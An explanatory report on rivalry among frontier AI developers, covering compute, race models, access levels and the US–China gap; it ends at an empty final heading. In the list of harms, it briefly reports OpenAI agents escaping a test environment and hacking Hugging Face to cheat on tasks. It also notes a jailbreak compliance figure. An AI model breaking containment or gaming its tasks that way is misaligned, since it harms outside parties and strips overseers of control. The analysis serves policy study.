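# Competition among AI developers, safety, and the case for broad access to advanced AI

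## AI developers, what they compete for, and who gets to use their models

Competition among AI developers is the rivalry between companies, and between the states behind them, to build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence. Much of it is ordinary business, but unusually, many of the people running these companies think their product could do harm on a very large scale, and say that their rivals leave them too little room for caution. Over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slowdown. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, discusses the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

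### The developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The five with the most computing power are all American, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini, and Meta Superintelligence Labs does similar work inside Meta, the owner of Facebook. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's company, which his rocket company SpaceX absorbed.

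Computing power is only a rough guide to who belongs on the list, because Epoch AI's definition also includes developers with fewer resources whose models are competitive worldwide. These are mainly the leading Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Even so, their best models are only months behind the best American ones.

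### What they compete for

AI developers compete most visibly for customers. OpenAI is mostly a consumer business, while Anthropic concentrates on serving companies, and Axios expected investors to notice the difference (*AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning*, 2026). Developers also compete for investors. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

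These sums make sense only when compared with the cost of computing power, to which Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion. Developers need specialised chips to run experiments, train models and run the finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each company's supply in units of one widely used chip, the Nvidia H100. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The order at the top is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million). But supply is clearly growing. OpenAI's rose about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly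 triple the 2025 figure.

Rival AI developers buy much of their computing power from one another. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose own lab competes with it, and has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Developers also hire researchers away from each other, sometimes with pay packages worth millions of dollars.

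Competition becomes a race when arriving first brings a large extra reward, so that each competitor gains from speed. In AI, the reward people most often have in mind is recursive self-improvement, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. The first developer to reach that point might pull far ahead of the others, because its progress would no longer be limited by the pace of human researchers. Nobody knows whether the lead would be that large or would last, but companies plan around the possibility. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. For governments, the reward is military and economic advantage, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, accordingly counts states as well as companies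 among the racers.

### What caution costs, and what it is for

Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power a developer spends on making models less likely to cause harm. All of these have other uses. A chip that is running tests for dangerous behaviour can't train the next model or serve paying customers at the same time, and OpenAI already had to divide its chips about evenly between research and its users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An engineer who is good at working out why a model misbehaves could often have made it more capable instead. Testing can also delay a release, and the developer earns nothing from public use of the model until then. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic spent weeks with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers trying to break the model's safeguards, for a total of thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement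 on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, argues that competition need not always reduce safety, because customers want systems that work and companies fear lawsuits. Some safety work therefore pays for itself, and the dispute is about work that costs companies more than it earns or saves them.

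Its purpose is to prevent three kinds of harm, all of which Anthropic listed for investors in its share filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

- Misuse is people employing a model to do damage, for instance to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic described attempts by users in unnamed countries to get help from Claude with research that could contribute to such weapons.
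- Loss of control is an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot stop it in time. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them.
- Concentration of power is a company, a government or a small group gaining so much from its control of advanced AI that nobody else can check it.

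### Why everyone can hurry when nobody wants to

Two ideas from economics explain how competitors who would all prefer more caution can end up with too little. Suppose two couriers serve the same street, and on each trip a restaurant pays a $10 bonus to whichever arrives first. If both stop at red lights, each wins half the time and averages $5 a trip. If only one runs the lights, that courier always wins. But running the lights risks injury, at an expected cost of $2 a trip to the courier who does it and $6 to pedestrians.

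The pedestrians' $6 is an externality, a cost that someone's action imposes on others. People give such costs too little weight, and in this example the couriers ignore them altogether. If the other courier stops at the lights, running them brings $8 (the bonus less the $2 risk), while stopping brings $5. If the other courier runs them, running them too brings $3, while stopping brings nothing. Each courier therefore does better by running the lights, whatever the other does. Both end up with $3 a trip instead of the $5 they would get if both stopped, and the pedestrians bear $12 worth of danger.

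That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. When, as here, everybody's best move leaves everybody worse off, the situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI believe they are in one. The couriers might both welcome a police officer at the junction to enforce a common rule, a limit that binds all competitors at once.

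Running the lights gains a courier half the bonus and costs $2, so if the bonus were less than $4, both couriers would stop without an officer. Much of the disagreement about AI is, in effect, about how big the bonus is and how much of the danger falls on the developer. Rivalry is also only part of the problem. A courier alone on the street, paid for fast delivery, could still choose to run the lights, because the $6 would still fall on someone else. For that reason, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the AI industry, distinguishes between the contest to be first, the hazard that each developer imposes on others, and impatience for early gains.

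### Who gets to use a model

After training a model, a developer has to decide who gets access to it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four broader levels are enough to follow most current arguments about access.

| Form of access | What someone outside the company can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
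|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; only the developer's staff use the model | There is nothing to withdraw |
| Staged access: selected users first, under conditions | Use the model, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public gets | Yes, if it runs on computers the developer controls |
| Public service: an app, or a connection for other software (an API) | Send requests and receive answers; sometimes adjust the model within set limits | Yes |
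| Open weights | Download the model's trained parameters, then run, study and alter it, safeguards included | No |

Developers use models internally even when they don't release them. Anthropic's filing, as Nolan quotes it, describes models that write "a large and growing share" of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. A developer can therefore work faster by using a model the public has never seen, and can also lose control of that model.

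The best-known recent case of staged access is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help, to a selected group so that they could repair their own and open-source software before others had a comparable model. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Outside researchers got no access, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the project's results. Anthropic has since made a similar division part of its regular product line. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those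 fields can apply for Mythos.

A developer that offers a model as a public service keeps it on machines the developer owns or rents, and users only send requests. The developer can watch for suspicious activity, limit how much anyone uses, and cut off individual users or everyone at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Access began returning on 1 July, after the government lifted the order, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

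A developer cannot cut off access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), and anyone who downloaded them can keep them whatever Moonshot or any government later decides. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral AI also favour this kind of release, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy. The largest models are too big for a home computer, so a user may have to rent hardware to run them. Releasing the weights also does not make a model fully open, which in Solaiman's scheme requires releasing the training data and the other components of the system.

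Restrictions on access can fail, leaving a model more widely available than its developer intended. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after twelve days. Solaiman also doubts that a developer can reliably restrict a download to approved users, since those users can pass the file on.

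Broad access means that a model is available to the general public, either through open weights or through a cheap and widely offered service. The developer can later restrict or withdraw access only if it offers the model as a service. Arguments for broad access often depend on whether that control is a protection or a danger.

### Three views of the rivalry

Many people conclude that competition makes AI developers less cautious, because each one cuts back on safety work for fear of falling behind the others. They propose a rule that applies to all of them. Some want the rule to impose pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

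Others answer that somebody will build advanced AI regardless, so careful developers should stay ahead. They argue that a careful company at the front can influence its rivals and governments in ways it could not if it were behind or outside the industry.

Advocates of broad access are wary of relying on a trusted leader. They believe advanced AI is safest when many people have access to it, because no company or government can then dominate the rest, and far more people can look for its faults and use it to defend themselves.

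The same people can hold more than one of these views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to pace itself, but Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that it will not do so alone.

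## The argument that competition makes developers less careful

People who make this argument usually accept that AI developers care about safety. They think developers are in the same position as the two couriers, because each keeps what it gains from speed while much of the added danger falls on its rivals and the public. A developer that slows down bears the losses from the delay alone, and everyone else shares the benefit.

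The argument applies to governments too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that anyone who disregards safety can build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work) more quickly and easily. A race between the United States and China would then leave less time to work out how to make such systems do what people intend, and would draw money and researchers away from that work. Officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of the technology to avoid falling behind a rival.

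### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

Companies in many industries compete to be first without becoming reckless, so anyone making the argument has to explain why AI would be different. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, offered an early explanation. They point out that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early. But a company that sells a dangerous drug loses customers, pays damages and has to answer to a regulator, so it bears much of the cost of its own carelessness.

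Askell and colleagues expected the same forces to act on AI developers, only more weakly. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model before they buy it, any more than airline passengers can judge the software that flies the plane. They could wait to see which models cause accidents, but an accident might be irreversible. Developers understand their own models only partly and may be overconfident about them. Many of the people at risk are not customers. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending, for example, the defendants suffer from its errors. Courts can make a company pay for such harm, but only up to what the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage very large risks. Regulators have as much trouble as customers in judging a model, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

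Competition then weakens whatever caution these forces produce. When one company spends less on safety to get ahead, the others do the same, and they can end up in much the same relative positions as before but with more dangerous systems.

Competitors are often in situations like this, and the public sometimes benefits. In a price war, for instance, all the sellers would be better off if they stopped, but customers pay less. Cutting safety is different because it can harm the public as well as the companies. Askell and colleagues therefore wanted companies to cooperate on a minimum level of safety and keep competing in other ways. They thought cooperation was more likely when companies trust each other, have a lot to gain together, and have a lot to lose if everybody cheats. It also helps if a company loses little when its rivals cheat and gains little by cheating itself.

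For most of the analysis, Askell and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies as if it were true can make it true.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first advanced AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winner's *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

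If there is no disaster, the winning team gets a payoff of 1 and a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster gives everybody 0. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that *e* = 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high just because coming second is worth very little, even if the teams don't hate each other.

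Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is higher by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with almost that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

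(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader's expected payoff is *s*, so it wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race. It therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result.

If *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The trailing team drops all precautions, and the leader cuts its own just enough to win. If *e* = 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. In this model, the leader is reckless only because another team is close behind. Once its lead, *D*, is as large as *e*, it can be completely safe and still win.

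Bova and colleagues used the model to study a proposal called a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit from advanced AI. By their formula, if the winner gave 60% of that profit to causes that every team valued as highly as its own success, an enmity of 1 would have the same effect as an enmity of 0.4. With the same gap between the teams, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 50%.

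Armstrong and colleagues also asked how dangerous a race is before anyone knows the gap. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability usually decides the race and cutting safety gains a team little. When *μ* is low, cutting safety can easily decide it. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
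|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here and in most other cases in the model. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

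The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With high enmity, it is usually most dangerous when every team's capability is public, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. When enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the last column, the race is safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Developers now compare their models on the same public tests, so they know much more about who is ahead. If the model is right, that has made the race more dangerous, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy would make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

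### More developers, and a prize worth less than nothing

In Armstrong's model, each additional team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models more firms sharing the same resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does.

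Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power. If two firms have 50 units each, each might use 20 for speed and 30 for safety. If five firms have 20 units each, each might use 14 for speed and only 6 for safety, because it has four rivals to beat instead of one. The industry's total for speed rises from 40 to 70, while the winning firm's total for safety falls from 30 to 6. These numbers are invented, but they match the direction of the result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting a fixed pool of computing power among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous.

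They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to be better off. With more firms than that, the danger is so great that reaching AGI makes even the winner worse off on average, yet the firms still race. In an article by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that each firm races because the others are racing and a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it took part.

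A simple example shows how this can be rational. Say that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, that a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Building AGI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 on average, so a firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying behind is worth −80 on average, so the firm does better by racing.

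This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology that might cause it. It also gives them a selfish reason to want regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support an industry-wide rule because it relieves the pressure on them to give up safety to keep pace.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on the number of firms. It does when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the prize is still worth having and a firm with more to spend can both pursue it and protect it. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous, presumably because firms racing mainly to keep others from winning spend the extra on speed. A government that restricted computing power could therefore make an industry of two or three firms less safe. Bueno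 de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, or in a cautious public project competing with private ones.

The finding that more developers means more danger doesn't depend on a fixed pool of resources. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, every developer brings its own computing power, and the chance of catastrophe still rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, so the direction matters more than the levels. In these figures, the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, individual developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case the paper calculates.

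In the same model, the chance of catastrophe with three developers falls from 75% to 12% if speed no longer helps a developer win the prize, and to 33% if the prize remains but each developer takes full account of the hazard from its own research. It falls to 6% under a common rule that sets the best speed for the developers as a group. Most of the danger therefore comes from the combination of the prize and the externality, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will accept three times as much of it for the same advantage over its rivals.

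### How much depends on there being a single winner

Armstrong's race has one winner, and the race Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe gives firms an enormous reward for being first. Being first may matter less in real markets. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case companies would compete to stay ahead.

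The argument would be weaker, but would still hold, if speed were rewarded less. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Even this advantage is enough to produce the 75% chance of catastrophe. Making the contest half as sensitive to speed lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

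Under different incentives, competition can make developers hold back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can either release a product immediately or test it first and release it later. A company that releases early wins a larger share of the market, but it also reveals whether its product is safe, and its rival learns from this because the two technologies are similar. When the product is fairly likely to be safe, both companies may release too soon. When it is riskier, each may wait for the other to go first, and they release fewer products than would maximize their combined profits. When it is riskier still, neither releases, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

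Choi and colleagues assume, however, that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. That isn't true of open-weight models, or of a system that has escaped its developer's control. They also give several reasons to expect being early in AI to give a lasting advantage. Users' conversations help improve a model, a better model speeds up the work on its successor, and customers dislike switching once an assistant has learned their habits.

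*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the assumption for states as well as companies. If winning is less valuable and racing more dangerous than advocates of racing think, racing may not be in a country's interest, in which case there is no prisoner's dilemma. But a government that believes the prize is enormous will still race, even if it is wrong.

### How much depends on safety slowing developers down

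In Armstrong's model, every gain in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. But some safety work pays for itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that strong competition will increase spending on safety for many kinds of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from the quality of a product. The paper excludes catastrophic risks, which it argues developers neglect under pressure to increase revenue quickly, and cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers have no easy way to reward a company for preventing a disaster that nobody has yet experienced, as they can when it fixes errors they see every day.

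Researchers might also find ways to make safety research more productive, which would help, but developers could use some of the benefit to go faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept to the same speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Requiring every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk more, but developers again respond by moving more of their remaining computing power into research, and the risk is still 54%.

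### How much depends on the harm falling on everyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even very severe possible harm won't stop developers from racing if it falls equally on everyone, because its severity then doesn't affect how much better winning is than losing. In the example above, if every firm loses 2,000 in a catastrophe instead of 200, building AGI is worth −740 and staying behind is worth −800. The firm still prefers to build it, by the same 60 as before.

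This works only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. If the firm could reduce the chance from 40% to 30% by taking more care, and still win, the extra care would be worth 30 to it if a catastrophe meant a loss of 200, and 210 if the loss were 2,000. So the prospect of a worse catastrophe may not persuade a firm to leave the race, but it gives the firm a stronger reason to be careful while racing. As in Armstrong's model, how much care the firm can take and still win depends on how close its rivals are.

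Many of the benefits of a developer's work also go to its users, which gives the developer a reason to be more cautious. Choi and colleagues show that a company with no competitors will release a product at the best time for society if it bears the same share of the possible harm as it receives of the benefits. If it received a quarter of the benefits but had to pay for all of the harm, it would be too cautious. The complaint that developers impose danger on others is therefore strongest for the largest disasters, where the damage could be many times what any company could pay.

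### What experts expect from competition

The models describe what rational competitors would do under certain assumptions. They can't establish how likely real competition is to end in disaster. The closest thing to an estimate comes from a survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks. One was competitive dynamics, which the researchers defined as AI developers or states racing for strategic or economic advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems.

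Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. On average, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% if organisations and governments took no new measures. The average severity of competitive dynamics was 3.49 out of 5, which tied with AI's dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest of the 24 risks.

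These figures are evidence that specialists take the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that competition makes developers less careful, because that claim is already part of the definition. The participants were experts in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The threshold is also much lower than human extinction or a permanent loss of control, so the 16.6% can't be compared with the probabilities in the models.

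The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics fell to about 7% when they assumed that organisations and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This was one of the largest drops for any risk in the study. The experts may have thought this problem easier to reduce than others, or the estimate may have fallen further because it started high. The researchers could not tell which, and they had left each expert to imagine what the efforts would be.

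## The argument that careful companies and democracies should stay ahead

Many people who accept that competition is dangerous doubt that anyone can end it. If somebody will build advanced AI regardless, a cautious developer that drops out leaves the decisions to less careful ones. A developer in front has time to stop and test a model or fix a fault and still finish first. Armstrong's model of two teams supports this, since in it the leader takes more care as its lead grows. Amodei applies the argument to both companies and countries.

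### The race to the top

Amodei set out the company version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build and test their models, and is not a fixed chance like a roll of dice. A careful company can therefore reduce the danger from its own models and from everyone else's. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its risk reports help the public judge the industry. Amodei calls this a race to the top, which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

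In Amodei's account, much of the pressure on rivals comes through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. The hiring effect is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and a company that loses them has a commercial reason to copy whatever attracted them. But it should work best for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival might publish a safety policy to win recruits back, but it probably wouldn't give up six months of progress for them.

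Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company further back can still influence others this way, only less powerfully. The case for leading rather than following closely therefore depends on how much influence a company would lose by holding back a little, which he doesn't estimate.

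He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead to do what it thought right. He gave an early example in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and the race started anyway, so one company's restraint may achieve little if others don't share it.

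Critics mainly object that people who distrusted the leading AI developers have repeatedly added another competitor. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a careful alternative to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. He noted that OpenAI, too, had begun by claiming it would build the technology the right way. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. In most mathematical models of AI races, more competitors mean more danger.

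Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes his announcement that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. This is one person's judgement, but few people have worked on the core technology at both companies.

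This history doesn't prove that founding Anthropic was a mistake. Its researchers might otherwise have made OpenAI or Google faster, and those companies might have been less careful without a rival known for safety. Amodei's own test is whether the total risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But the history weakens the assumption that a company founded by careful people will stay careful once it is ahead, because by Amodei's account OpenAI did not.

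### The same argument for countries

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an influential argument for a national lead in AI. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and he wanted the United States to compete fiercely to build it first. He argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The country could "cash in" part of its lead at the most dangerous moment by putting more work into alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

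Anthropic's *2028* (2026) updates the argument. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove that limit. AI could also shift the military balance. If a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

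Anthropic also argues that a close race with China would make American companies less careful and governments reluctant to regulate them. It thinks Chinese developers are behind on safety. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that China should not lead, at least as its developers work now, but they don't show that American developers are careful enough.

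The main tool for keeping the lead is US export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. When DeepSeek produced a strong model cheaply in early 2025, many people concluded that the controls had failed, but Amodei disagreed. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, but that at any moment a developer with more chips can build a better model. Cheaper training helps both sides, so the side with more chips stays ahead. Anthropic adds that the advantage compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods.

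Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But US export controls have gaps. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies can legally rent restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres because the law covers sales but not remote use. Anthropic wants the government to close both routes. Its executive Tarun Chhabra told the US Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up (Chhabra, 2025). Some critics of Anthropic also support export controls, including Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, although he thinks an aggressively adversarial attitude makes a good outcome less likely.

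The Trump administration also wants to lead, but for different reasons, and it has sometimes done the opposite of what Anthropic recommends. It has been much clearer about wanting the lead than about using it for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that America will stay ahead of China. In September 2026 he played down calls for a slowdown, and his administration wants to remove regulations that it considers unnecessary obstacles to winning. Yet it has repeatedly loosened the chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It has also agreed to an incident hotline with China, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies.

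### How far China is behind

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models in months, using an index that combines results from many tests. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In a separate comparison from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this suggests that China was closer to the United States than usual in early 2026.

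Other measurements compare scores. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. But Stanford University's AI Index had already put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026), so these figures can't all belong to one trend. They also can't be converted into a lead in months. When the best models are close to full marks on a test, a gap of a few percentage points can mean a large difference in ability.

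However, in the most recent report, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation. Most of this evidence fits a lead of four to nine months, but there is no agreement on whether the lead is growing. The evidence also covers only released models, and the leading American companies use more powerful ones internally.

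The gap is small partly because of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, collecting huge numbers of answers from American models and training their own models on those answers. This gives them some of the stronger model's abilities for a fraction of what it cost to develop. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July Anthropic was telling Washington that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way.

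How much distillation contributes is uncertain. Anthropic also credits China's talented researchers and access to restricted chips. In 2025, Amodei attributed DeepSeek's success to the normal fall in costs and to engineering innovations as good as those of American companies. The August 2026 essay *America First* discusses researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of the different factors, but treats its implications as speculation. Anthropic is also not neutral, because it competes with cheap Chinese models.

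A company that sells access to its best model to some extent helps its rivals catch up. Anthropic has responded by barring companies in China, and companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese ones, from using its models. If the ban works, it preserves the lead, but it also gives China another reason to build models without American help.

### Why a race for superintelligence may defeat its own purpose

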